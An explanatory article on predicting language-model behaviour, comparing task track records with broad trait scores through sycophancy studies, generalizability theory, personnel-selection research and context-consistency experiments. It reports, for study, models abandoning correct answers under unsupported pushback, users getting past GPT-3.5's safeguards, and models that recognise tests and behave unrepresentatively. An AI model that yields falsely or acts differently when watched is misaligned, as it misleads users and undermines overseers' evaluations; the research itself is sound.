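# Predicting what an AI model will do: its record on a task compared with broad trait evaluations

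## What is being predicted, and from what kinds of evidence

Predicting what an AI model will do means estimating how often, or how well, it will do a particular thing in use. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents. Companies want these estimates before they choose a model, developers want them before they release one, and regulators want them before they permit one. There are two broad kinds of evidence. One is how the model has behaved so far on the same sort of task. The other is its general scores for things like reasoning, honesty or safety, which developers publish alongside new models.

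A company that runs a homework helper for schoolchildren may want to know how often the model will abandon a correct answer because a pupil wrongly disputes it. Researchers class this behaviour as *sycophancy*, undue deference to the user. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses the term "unsupported yielding" for cases where the model first answers correctly, then abandons that answer when the user pushes back without offering new information. The company can calculate its rate by dividing the number of these cases by the number of questions the model first answered correctly. The paper treats separately the cases where the model starts out wrong and corrects itself after the user supplies relevant evidence. A homework helper should make such corrections, so a count of all changed answers would mislead the company.

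The company could check its logs. If pupils wrongly disputed 500 correct answers last term and the model gave way on 60, the company could forecast that it will give way in 12% of such disputes next term. That forecast rests on the model's *track record*, which is what people have already observed it do on this kind of task. A company with no logs could write 500 new homework questions, have someone play a pupil who wrongly disputes the correct answers, and count how often the model gives way. A fresh test on tasks drawn from the intended use is a *work-sample test*. The company could also look up the model's published score for sycophancy or honesty, and reason that a model with a good score will keep to its correct answers when pupils dispute them. A test is a *trait-style evaluation* when people read its score as a general property of the model and use it to predict many kinds of behaviour.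 Using such a score takes an extra step, because the company still has to work out how often a model that scores, say, 80 points for honesty will give way to pupils.

### Task classes and criteria

The *criterion* is the later behaviour being forecast, here the rate of unsupported yielding among next term's pupils. A *task class* is a set of tasks similar enough that behaviour on some of them is a usable guide to behaviour on the others. For sycophancy, even small differences between tasks make behaviour on one a poor guide to behaviour on another.

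*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment on eleven frontier models that replayed a single committed answer with and without a line of pushback, varying the kind of pushback and the task. The models' ranking when the user stated an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking when the user only challenged the answer, so no single sycophancy score could predict both. Track records have a similar problem, because logs of pupils who say "my teacher got 12" may poorly predict how a model will respond to pupils who just type "are you sure?". The effects were also several times larger on questions where the model was close to undecided, so a harder syllabus could make a model give in more often even if the model hasn't changed.

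Sycophancy benchmarks differ in the behavior they test, as well as in how they word a challenge. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one such benchmark, describes tests that escalate a scripted rebuttal through four levels, tests of whether a model props up the user's self-image, and tests of whether it accepts a false premise in a proof. A company that picks a model for its low sycophancy score should check which of these the benchmark tested.

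### Capability and propensity

*Capability* is what a model can do when it tries, and *propensity* is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* (2024) gives an example from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. GPT-3.5 usually refused requests for harmful content, but users who got round its safeguards showed that it could produce such content. The homework question is about propensity because it counts only questions the model can answer.

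*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on exercises with a wrong suggestion from the user added to each. When the suggestion came with an incorrect justification that another model had produced, average performance fell by 34% in relative terms, compared with 11% and 7% in two milder conditions. Resistance to the suggestions correlated only weakly with reasoning ability. Some of the top performers, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, became highly vulnerable, so a buyer who chose a model for its reasoning could have ended up with one that was easily misled.

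Many published scores mix what a model can do with what it tends to do. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* points out that tests presented as measures of honesty often check whether answers are true. A more knowledgeable model will score higher on such a test even if it is no more likely to say what it believes. Competence may therefore explain part of any correlation between the score and good conduct.

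### How to tell a good forecast from a bad one

*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts the criterion, and researchers usually express it as a correlation. The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The Spearman correlation uses ranks instead, so it measures only how well the two orderings agree. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. A *baseline* is a simple forecast that a better method has to beat, such as "the same rate as last time". Without a baseline, readers can't tell whether a forecast was accurate only because the question was easy.

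Benchmark results can correlate perfectly with how models behave in use and still be inaccurate predictions of that behavior. Suppose every model gives in to real pupils exactly twice as often as it does on a benchmark. The correlation across models is then 1, so someone choosing among ten models can rely on the benchmark's ranking. But someone who deploys one of them and uses its benchmark rate as a forecast will expect only half the errors that occur.

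### Whose past

In its strictest sense, "the model's past" means the earlier behaviour of the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds). A forecast based on that behaviour can still fail, because the users, instructions or connected tools may have changed since.

A model's record on a task may come from a previous version, because developers retrain their models. A tutoring company's logs, for example, may describe a model that no longer answers its pupils. Even light retraining can change a model's behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained models further on records of their own behaviour to try to improve their *self-reports*, which are a model's statements about its traits or what it would do. The models learned to make some narrow self-predictions, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

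A record can also mean the behaviour of other models of the same kind. For example, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites an older result by Laban and colleagues, in which simply asking "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks. For a new model with no history, that may be the best figure available, but it cannot distinguish the model from its rivals. How much this weakens the prediction depends on the amount of *model-specific variation*, meaning differences in behaviour across situations that are peculiar to one model. If there is little of it, the general record predicts nearly as well as the model's own.

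### Signs and samples

Wernimont and Campbell raised this issue about hiring in 1968, when they complained that psychologists used tests as *signs* of an underlying predisposition when they could use them as *samples* of a person's characteristic behaviour. As Smith recounts in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (1991), they advised searching an applicant's work history for specific examples of the behaviour the job requires, and setting a work sample or simulation if there were none. In the homework case, that means checking the logs first, then testing the model on the 500 fresh questions. Smith reports several reasons why samples might predict better. A complex task lets abilities interact, which a sum of separate aptitude scores would miss. A work sample also captures the methods people really use, or it may simply identify those with more experience.

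The same year, Walter Mischel published a book criticizing the idea of signs from within personality research. Looking back on the book in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) recalls Theodore Newcomb's 1929 study of 51 boys at a summer camp. Newcomb recorded how outgoing each boy was in 21 situations, and the average correlation between pairs of situations was about 0.14. Decades of similar studies found similarly low correlations. As Mischel's critics stressed, averaging over many situations does recover stable overall differences between people.

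What Mischel and his collaborators found later matters more for the present question. People varied a great deal from one type of situation to another, yet behaved stably within situations that formed a type. At another camp, a child could be among the least aggressive when teased and unusually irritable when praised, and such patterns persisted. Mischel calls them "if ... then ..." signatures. Situations of one type, in this sense, are very nearly what a task class is supposed to be, and the eleven models whose ranking changed with the form of the pushback look a little like those children. (Whether each model's pattern is as stable as the children's is a separate matter, which rankings alone cannot settle.)

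Personnel research has compared signs, such as tests of general mental ability, with samples of the work itself. The samples predict job performance only slightly better, a smaller gap than the slogan about past behaviour suggests. A standard 1998 summary put the correlation with job performance at 0.51 for mental ability tests and 0.54 for work samples. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that both figures were inflated. Test scores can vary less among people already in a job than among applicants, which shrinks the correlation, so earlier analysts had scaled it back up. They took the scaling factor from studies of applicants and applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, and because employers had mostly hired them on other grounds, there was little shrinkage to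 correct. The revised estimates are 0.31 for mental ability tests and 0.33 for work samples, with structured interviews highest at 0.42.

Work samples had only a tiny lead over the general test both before and after the correction, but newer data widened it. In a follow-up article, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of 113 studies from this century that puts the validity of mental ability tests at 0.23, and they conclude that job-specific predictors tend to outperform general ones, including broad personality scores. They also stress that validity varies widely. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of estimated validities runs from 0.18 to 0.66. Critics reply that the old correction is sometimes right even for existing employees, and Sackett and colleagues agree that it can be in unusual cases.

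The evidence for work samples has three weaknesses. Of the 54 work-sample studies behind the 0.33 figure, 53 used people already doing the job, so hardly any of that evidence is prediction in the strict sense of testing first and observing later. A test can also closely resemble the job and still fail to predict performance. Smith describes three tests for sewing-machine operators that were nearly identical to parts of the real work, but their correlations with piece-rate earnings were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08. Smith also relays a warning that when a work sample predicts another, longer work sample, the high correlation may show only that the test is consistent with itself. AI research is very vulnerable to this last problem because studies of models so often use another benchmark as the criterion.

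### Where the comparison with employees breaks down

Evaluators can routinely give a model the same task thousands of times with no memory of earlier attempts, which an employer cannot do with a candidate. The replay experiment on the eleven models depended on this. If the trials are independent, a yielding rate of 12% from 500 trials has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and 5,000 trials reduce it to less than one. Employers use general tests partly because good work samples are expensive and make sense only for experienced applicants. These reasons are weak for a model that can attempt any task right away, though good samples are still hard to get when the behaviour is rare or too dangerous to provoke.

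Copying also makes forecasting errors more serious. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, unlike a thousand employees, so a forecast that is wrong about one copy is wrong about all of them at once. Retraining can make earlier evidence less reliable because it can change a model's character between evaluation and use, which rarely happens to people between an interview and their first day of work.

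Personnel psychologists compute validity over hundreds or thousands of people, but a study of AI models may have only a dozen subjects. With eleven models, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.85. Many reported correlations between safety scores are best read with that interval in mind.

People and models may both behave differently in a test than they usually do. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, what someone can do under observation for a short time, from typical performance over months, and expect ability tests to predict maximum performance better. A model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and its behavior in the test may then be unrepresentative.

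### Scoring the predictions themselves

One could test which evidence predicts a model's behaviour by grading the predictions made from it. Chan proposes this in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In what Chan calls a prediction evaluation, someone runs an initial set of tests on a model and gives the results to a forecaster, such as the developer's own evaluation team. The forecaster predicts how the model will behave on a separate set of tests without being able to run them. A judge then compares the predictions with what the model did.

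Chan describes a regulator that licenses risky models. The regulator builds new tests of the same kind of task as the developer's, but with more varied inputs. It describes each test in detail and asks the developer to predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed. If the developer does little better than chance, it evidently does not understand how its own results generalise, and the regulator might demand more testing, stricter monitoring or a delay.

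Beating chance is a weak standard here. Chan's example puts chance near 50%, but if the model succeeds on nine tasks in ten, a forecaster who always answers yes will score 90% without understanding the model. Chan also suggests a better test, in which the developer must predict more accurately than a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. The same design could directly compare the two kinds of evidence. One forecaster would get the model's record on the task class, another would get its trait scores, and both would predict the same unseen tests.

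Underestimating a dangerous capability usually does more harm than overestimating it. But if a regulator punishes only underestimates, developers will learn to overstate their models' capabilities, so Chan would also grade the reasoning behind each prediction.

Chan is unsure whether forecasting is worth the trouble. A developer who doubts its test results could just run more tests, and the homework company clearly should, because its questions are plentiful and easy to produce. The case for forecasting is strongest where a deployed model will face more situations than anyone can test beforehand. Chan also allows that people may be uniformly poor at predicting these results, which would be useful to learn once but would leave little reason to keep grading their predictions.

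## Theory: when a record should predict better than a trait score

We can work out beforehand whether a model's logs or its honesty score should better predict how often it will give way in disputes with next term's pupils. The answer depends on how much of the model's behaviour is specific to this task, whether that task-specific behaviour lasts, and how many disputes the logs contain.

### Five parts of a rate

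Generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, is the tool for this. Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972), in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, start from the fact that people who use a test score rarely care about the particular questions, day or examiner, since others would have served as well. The score is therefore a sample, and its users need to know how far it generalises. To show this, the theory splits the variation in scores by source.

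Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, give the simplest split, for people who each take several versions of a test. A score is the overall average, plus an effect of the person, plus an effect of the version, plus a remainder. The remainder mixes a person's peculiar reaction to one version with plain luck, because each person takes each version only once. Evaluators can repeat a version with the same model, so they can separate the two. That gives five parts:

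observed rate = overall average + the model's general tendency + the pull of the situation + the model's own deviation in that situation + sampling noise

In an invented example for the homework helper, models on average give way in 15% of disputes of all kinds. The helper's model is firmer than most, which subtracts 6 points, and pupils are slightly harder to resist than other users, which adds 1. The result is 10%, the best prediction the company could make from even a perfect trait score. But this model gives way to pupils 5 points more often than that, so its true rate with them is 15%. In a log of 100 disputes, chance adds another 3 points, so the company sees 18%.

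Whether the company needs all the parts depends on what it wants to know. Shavelson and Webb explain that the effect of a test version doesn't matter when people are only compared with one another, because it is the same for everyone. Likewise, the company can ignore how persuasive pupils are in general if it is choosing between two models, but not if it wants to forecast a rate.

The individual deviations can be as large as the general differences. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers each questioned 20 disaster survivors, and two raters scored the survivors' anxiety. The variance between survivors was 1.84, and the variance from particular pairings of survivor and interviewer was 1.82. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of the anxiety score was only 0.33 with one interviewer and one rater, and 0.56 with two of each.

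### The record against the trait score

The model's own deviation is *d* during the period of the logs and *d′* in later use. The two can differ if the model or its conditions of use have changed. Across many models, each averages zero and has variance τ², so τ is the typical size of a deviation. Their correlation is ρ, which is 1 if every model's deviation stays the same and 0 if the earlier deviation doesn't help predict the later one.

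The trait forecast adds up the overall average, the model's general tendency and the effect of the situation. If we assume for now that all three are correct, the forecast's only error is *d′*, so its average squared error is τ².

The raw record simply repeats the rate in the logs, which is the "same rate as last time" baseline. It contains the same three parts, but it also carries the old deviation and the sampling noise *e*, so it misses by *d* + *e* − *d′*. For *n* independent trials with a true rate *p*, the noise has variance s² = p(1−p)/n. Squaring the miss and averaging over many models gives

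τ² + τ² − 2ρτ² + s² = s² + 2τ²(1−ρ)

The record therefore predicts better than the trait score when s² is smaller than τ²(2ρ−1). This requires ρ to be greater than one half, however long the record is. A million logged disputes would remove the noise but not the error that comes from change. Using the old rate as the forecast creates that error in two ways, because it includes old quirks that have gone and leaves out new ones that have appeared.

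Nobody has to choose one forecast or the other, though. The company can start from the trait forecast and move part of the way towards the record:

forecast = trait forecast + w × (record − trait forecast)

The average squared error is then τ² − 2wρτ² + w²(τ² + s²), which is smallest when

w = ρτ² / (τ² + s²)

The fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) is the share of the gap between the record and the trait forecast that reflects a real deviation rather than luck. Multiplying by ρ discounts the part of the deviation that won't last. With this weight, the squared error falls to τ² − ρ²τ⁴/(τ² + s²), which is below τ² unless ρ is zero. So adding the record improves the forecast even when the record alone would predict worse than the trait forecast.

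For example, if *p* is 0.10, τ is 0.05 and ρ is 0.8, the typical errors (the square roots of the average squared errors) are as follows.

| Trials in the record | Trait score alone | Raw record | Combination | Weight on the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0.042 | 0.36 |
| 60 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.75 |
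| No limit | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.80 |

The record predicts better than the trait score once it has more than 60 trials. With 30 trials it predicts worse, but combining the two still works better than using the trait score alone. After a few hundred trials, a longer log adds little, and the company would learn more by finding out whether next term's pupils will resemble last term's.

The company that expected 10% and saw 18% in 100 disputes should therefore forecast about 14.7%. If it had seen 6 failures in 30 disputes (20%), it should forecast 13.6%. People don't usually discount short records this way. Kahneman and Tversky (1972) report in *On the Psychology of Prediction* that people tend to predict whatever best matches their impression of a case, with little regard for how common the outcome is or how accurate the evidence is. A manager who has watched a model give in to 6 of 30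 pupils will probably forecast 20%.

The same formula applies to a work-sample test. Its ρ is usually higher than that of old logs because the test uses the current model. The company can also choose *n*. But ρ drops if the 500 fresh questions differ from what pupils really ask, or if the model detects the test and behaves unusually well.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

*Independent trials.* If 100 disputes come from 20 pupils with five each, some of them repeat the same information. With a correlation of 0.25 between disputes from the same pupil, the log contains only as much information as 50 independent trials, and in the illustration the raw record would predict worse than the trait score.

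More trials also won't correct a biased count. Companies often have another AI model grade the logs, and a lenient judge will be just as lenient over 5,000 disputes as over 50. *CyclicJudge* (2026) split the variance in the scores that such judges gave to five models' answers. For Claude, differences between judges contributed 0.427, slightly more than differences between the scenarios it was answering (0.393).

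The comparison assumes that the link from trait to behaviour is known, which favours the trait score. In practice, the company's conversion from honesty score to yielding rate is partly a guess. Suppose it is typically off by 3 points and that the error stays constant. This adds 0.0009 to the trait forecast's squared error and nothing to the record's, because the logs already reflect how pupils affect the model. The break-even point falls from 60 trials to about 38. A long enough record can now predict better with ρ as low as 0.32, so the one-half rule holds strictly only if the conversion is perfect.

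The result assumes that the spread, τ, is stable and known, and it is very sensitive to τ's value. The record predicts better than the trait score after 15 trials if τ is 0.10, but only after 375 if τ is 0.02. The combination also loses its guarantee if the assumed τ is wrong. A company that assumes 0.05 when the true value is 0.02 will give a record of 100 trials too much weight, and its typical error will be 0.022, compared with 0.020 for the trait score alone.

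Estimating τ requires data on many models. Shavelson and Webb call the instability of such variance estimates the Achilles heel of the theory. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), models' individual reactions to particular benchmarks accounted for about 59% of the random variance. But with only five models, the 95% interval for the reliability of their overall safety scores ran from 0 to 0.88. The correlation ρ is even harder to estimate because it requires records from two periods for each of many models.

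The formula for s² also gives the wrong answer when a log contains no failures. An observed failure rate of zero makes the calculated noise zero, which would mean the true rate is known to be exactly zero. Such a log can only put an upper limit on the true rate.

### Broad scores for broad questions

The derivation so far concerns one task class. Broad scores look much better when the criterion is an average over many. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the correlation between one average over *k* situations and another average over *k* similar ones, when single situations correlate at *r*:

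kr / (1 + (k−1)r)

For the 21 situations in Newcomb's study of boys at camp, which had an average correlation of 0.14, the result is 0.77. It is higher because the boys' individual reactions to particular situations largely cancelled out, not because the boys were more consistent. According to *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019), Epstein showed the same effect in data in 1979, finding for several kinds of response that reliability rises as researchers average over more occasions.

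Averaging helps far less in predicting behaviour in a single situation. Under the same assumptions, even a perfect measure of how outgoing each boy was overall would correlate at only 0.37 (the square root of 0.14) with his behaviour in any one situation. A broad score's high reliability is therefore no evidence that it will predict behaviour on a particular task.

For the models in the illustration, the typical deviation is 5 points in one task class. Averaged over 25 task classes, it is only 1 point if the deviations are unrelated. A regulator who wants to know how often a model misbehaves across everything people use it for should therefore prefer a broad score to a long log of homework disputes, because a forecast based on the log would apply the model's deviation in those disputes to every other use.

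Research on attitudes reached this conclusion after many weak results. By the late 1960s, psychologists had run at least 45 studies that tried to predict people's behaviour from their stated attitudes, and the correlations were rarely above 0.30. In *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021) argue that the correlations were weak because researchers had measured general attitudes, such as those towards a racial group or the church, and used them to predict a single act chosen for convenience. In a 1974 study of religion, general attitudes mostly failed to predict single acts but correlated at 0.61 to 0.71 with a total score across 100 religious behaviours.

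Narrowing the predictor to match the behaviour also improves prediction. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) described attitudes and behaviours by their target, action, context and time, and found strong relations only where at least the target and the action matched. The cleanest evidence is a 1995 meta-analysis, which Ajzen and colleagues cite, of eight experiments that varied the match and held everything else constant. Attitudes towards the specific act had a correlation of 0.54 with behaviour, compared with 0.13 for general attitudes.

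That gap is large, but it doesn't show that records predict better than traits, because both predictors were attitudes rather than records of past conduct. A narrow question about giving way to pupils might match the criterion as well as the logs do. Participants also reported much of the behaviour themselves, including the 100 religious acts, and a wish to look consistent may have raised some of the correlations.

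Repeating one task and adding new tasks solve different problems. Ajzen and colleagues stress that even a perfectly measured single behaviour can't capture the meaning of something as broad as discrimination. In the five-part split, more trials of the same task reduce the sampling noise but don't change the model's own deviation.

This creates a trade-off when the number of trials is limited, which Cronbach and Gleser named the bandwidth-fidelity dilemma. Suppose an evaluator can run 1,000 trials. Running them all on one task class gives an excellent record there, with sampling noise of about 1 point, but a poor idea of the model in general. Spreading them over 50 classes gives a good general average, but only 20 trials per class, too few for any class's record to predict better than the trait score alone. Generalizability theory helps with such plans because an evaluator who has estimated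 the sources of variance can calculate the reliability of designs nobody has run. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, uses it to assess whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both.

### What must hold before a score supports a prediction

The derivation assumed that the trait forecast started with a correct general tendency and a correct conversion, but for a published benchmark score, someone has to establish both. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adapts a framework from educational testing for this purpose. It treats validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, so the same benchmark can support one conclusion but not another.

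The further a conclusion goes beyond the benchmark, the more conditions it depends on. The score generalises to new questions of the same kind if the test questions played no part in building the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are plenty of them. It extends to other benchmarks if performance also holds up on related problems and data, and under other ways of scoring. It supports conclusions about the task itself if the benchmark also captures what matters about the task, covers its varieties and scores it sensibly. These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones may be enough in a particular case.

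For an abstract property such as honesty, Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for more: a theory of what the property is and how it relates to others, and test items that represent the behaviour the theory connects with it. They concede that this is hard even for human intelligence after decades of work, and that nobody knows whether theories about humans transfer to language models. The homework company would then still have to infer from a general honesty score how the model will respond to pupils who dispute their answers.

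A forecast from the track record needs fewer assumptions than one from a trait score, because it requires only the conditions for generalising. It depends almost entirely on one of them, that next term's disputes come from the same population as last term's. No statistic computed from last term's logs can confirm this, and a new syllabus would make it false.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to rank image-recognition systems. When a team rebuilt the test set using the original procedure, models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image collections gave similar results. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept ImageNet as a guide to which model is better, but not to how often a model will be wrong.

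In terms of the five parts, the new photographs strongly affected every model, while the models' own deviations were too small to change their order. A broad score is a good basis for choosing a model under those conditions. The opposite was true of the eleven models in the sycophancy experiment, whose ranking broke down when the wording of the challenge changed. Image recognition, a capability, may be more uniform across situations than a propensity like giving way to users, but two examples are too few to establish that.

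Even rankings are reliable only when the models really differ in performance. Freiesleben and Zezulka also examine a 2017 contest to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out, which compared 160 statistical models. When researchers redrew the test sample at random, the top-ranked model for predicting school grades changed more than half the time.

Even a forecast that passes all these checks isn't enough to decide whether to deploy the model. Freiesleben and Zezulka also require a decision rule that reflects the real benefits and drawbacks, treats groups fairly and has no harmful side effects on the wider system. The rate among pupils who write in a second language could be much higher than the 14.7% average. And if schools adopted a pass mark on a published sycophancy test, developers would have a reason to train their models for that test, and the score might then no longer predict what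 happens with pupils.

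## Experiments on consistency: the same model in changed contexts

The weight a record deserves depends on how large a model's own deviations are and how long they last. Experimenters can learn about both by keeping the model fixed and changing only the context. If its behaviour hardly changes, almost any evidence about the model is good enough for a forecast. If it changes a lot, the homework company's logs and the published honesty score both predict behaviour well only in conditions like those that produced them.

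Four things can make the same model behave differently. Chat models usually choose each word partly at random (random sampling), so the homework helper may stick to an answer in one run and abandon it in the next, even with identical input. The wording may also differ, as when one pupil types "are you sure?" and another types "that can't be right". The situation may differ too, if a pupil has an exam tomorrow or has just told the model about a terrible day. Finally, the company may instruct the model to adopt a persona, such as a strict examiner or an easygoing older brother.

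A long log averages out sampling noise. It also averages out differences in wording and circumstance if next term's pupils bring the same mix. It doesn't average out the effect of the persona, so if the company rewrites the persona over the holidays, the tutor may behave very differently from how it did in the old logs.

### General questions and particular choices

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models a general question about a principle and then gave them scenarios where the principle should apply. They call the general answer the *stated preference* and the choice in a scenario the *revealed preference*, terms from economics. They wrote 23 general questions about moral dilemmas, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other matters, and reworded each one ten times. The scenarios changed one detail at a time, such as the odds or the role of the person choosing, and some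 added a light persona ("You are Kate").

The measure of inconsistency is the gap between two probabilities:

D = |Pr(principle in the scenarios) − Pr(principle in the general question)|

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten rewordings but follows it in only half of the scenarios, D is 0.4. D averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Which model was less consistent depended on the subject. On reciprocity, D was 0.617 for GPT-4.1 and 0.288 for Gemini, but on moral dilemmas it was 0.241 and 0.423. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral replies to about 84% of the general questions, so Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison. It did make choices in the scenarios, but its general answers would not have helped predict them.

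These gaps probably overstate the inconsistency. If a model had no settled view, comparing ten of its answers to a general question with ten of its choices in scenarios would produce an average gap of about 0.18 by chance alone. Some scenarios also don't test the stated principle. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, although the stated principle covered sacrificing only one. Another general question is about what people look for in a partner, while its scenarios are about what Peter or Kate wants. Ajzen and Fishbein found that attitudes predict behaviour poorly when the targets differ like this.

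Pairs of scenarios that differ in one detail are better evidence, because they don't depend on the general question. GPT-4.1 chose a more attractive partner over a richer one when answering as Peter, but chose the richer one when answering as Kate. It attributed Kate's choice to compatibility and never mentioned her sex. A company that had logged only Peter's choices would have wrongly predicted that Kate would choose the more attractive partner.

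### Irrelevant surroundings

A harder test of consistency is to change something that should make no difference. Psychologists and philosophers have done this to people in the long person-situation debate, which Mischel's book helped to start. Situationists, who doubt that traits explain much, cite experiments in which people became more helpful when they smelled cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they heard a lawnmower. Their critics question the experiments, or redefine traits to include sensitivity to situations. Others reply that virtue is a rare skill, so the experiments show only that most people lack it.

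In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one might describe a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which could excuse someone from their usual duties. In the main experiment, the model read a story and then, after the word "Later", faced a choice such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

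The study varies only the situation. Shaw and colleagues read the probability of each option directly from the model's output, which removes the noise of random sampling, and they averaged over both orders of the options. They then calculated

probability of the moral action = p(follows the rule) / (p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule))

On clear-cut choices, unpleasant stories lowered this probability for Llama-3.2-3B by an average of more than 30 percentage points compared with no story. Unpleasantness explains only part of that drop, because every kind of story lowered it, including the pleasant ones. Compared with a neutral story, the largest drop for any model was just over 10 points. GPT-4.1, the only model in the study that wasn't small, often showed no statistically significant shift.

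Models also judged other people more harshly after an unpleasant story. Qwen3-4B was over 15 points more likely to call an everyday action wrong after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. The effects were smaller and less consistent when models judged long accounts of real disputes from an internet forum, and pictures shifted choices by only a point or two. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger for two of them. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

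Shaw and colleagues take no side on human traits, but they argue that their results support a situationist view of models. The results are more mixed. Unpleasant stories pushed most models in the same direction, so much of the situation's effect is shared across models. As with ImageNet, a buyer could therefore still use a moral benchmark without distractors to choose between models, but its rate would be too favourable wherever users arrive upset. The homework company's logs avoid this problem because they already include pupils' bad days. However, Llama and GPT-4.1 differ in sensitivity, and such a benchmark can't detect that difference.

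### Imagined lives and assigned personas

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, changed the situation much more drastically. They gave models a human personality questionnaire before and after telling them that they were in one of six places, such as a bar, or had been through one of six life events, such as a divorce. The questionnaire measures the *Big Five* traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions), each scored up to 60. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b. They also tested AutoGen and CAMEL, two frameworks that turn a model into an agent, both running GPT-4o-mini.

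Five repeated runs without an imagined situation gave nearly the same scores, so random sampling had little effect. Imagined situations changed the scores much more. A divorce, for example, lowered GPT-4o-mini's extraversion by 10.3 points and raised its neuroticism by 11.6. Claude's neuroticism rose by more than 14 points and its conscientiousness fell by more than 12.

The prompts told the models to take the situation into account, so a model that reported more anxiety was following its instructions. These results are not evidence that a model works less carefully after someone mentions a divorce. The benchmark's one test of performance is also inconclusive, because one passage of the paper links stressful events to worse reasoning, while its summary of the same results links them to better reasoning. The paper's claim that life events change models far more than people is doubtful too.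 Its table gives divorce an average effect of 0.071 on Claude and 0.051 on humans, and 0.071 is hard to reconcile with shifts of more than 12 points.

The results for agent frameworks may be the most useful part of the study for someone deploying a model. Placing GPT-4o-mini in various locations typically lowered its conscientiousness score by about 2 points when it answered directly, but by nearly 20 when it answered through the AutoGen framework. The weights were the same in both cases. A model's record as a plain chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent built on it will behave.

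Yu and colleagues also varied the assigned persona, but only for GPT-4o-mini. Its extraversion score averaged 52.5 when they asked for a highly extraverted persona and 20.9 when they asked for the opposite. An imagined divorce then lowered the first score by 3.3 points and raised the second by 0.7, so the persona changed the score about ten times as much as the event did. They conclude that assigning a high level of a trait keeps it stable, but the limits of the scale probably explain part of this, since a score near the top has little room to rise.

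### Games against other players

Experiments with games are closer to real conduct than questionnaires are, because the model has to choose an action that affects another player's reward. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

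In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in games of this general type. They varied the instructions and the situation, including who the other player was. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices tended to match their own as with a copy whose choices did. Their apparent special treatment of copies therefore came from expecting the other player to choose as they did. Someone who defined the task class as "games against copies of itself" would have mispredicted games against similar strangers.

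The models also differed in how they responded to the same change. An identical instruction to be "rational" moved some model families in opposite directions, so a forecaster would need evidence about the particular model rather than a general rule about the instruction's effect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that models also responded in drastically different ways to information about how closely the other player resembled them.

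Za and colleagues then tried to predict each model's behaviour in new scenarios from its choices in just five to ten others. Their method accounted for about half of the variation on average (an R² of 0.51), and 70% at best. An R² of 0 means a forecast does no better than always giving the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Both the samples and the new scenarios were strategic games, so the result supports prediction within a broad family of tasks, but doesn't show whether a model that cooperates in games will be candid with a pupil.

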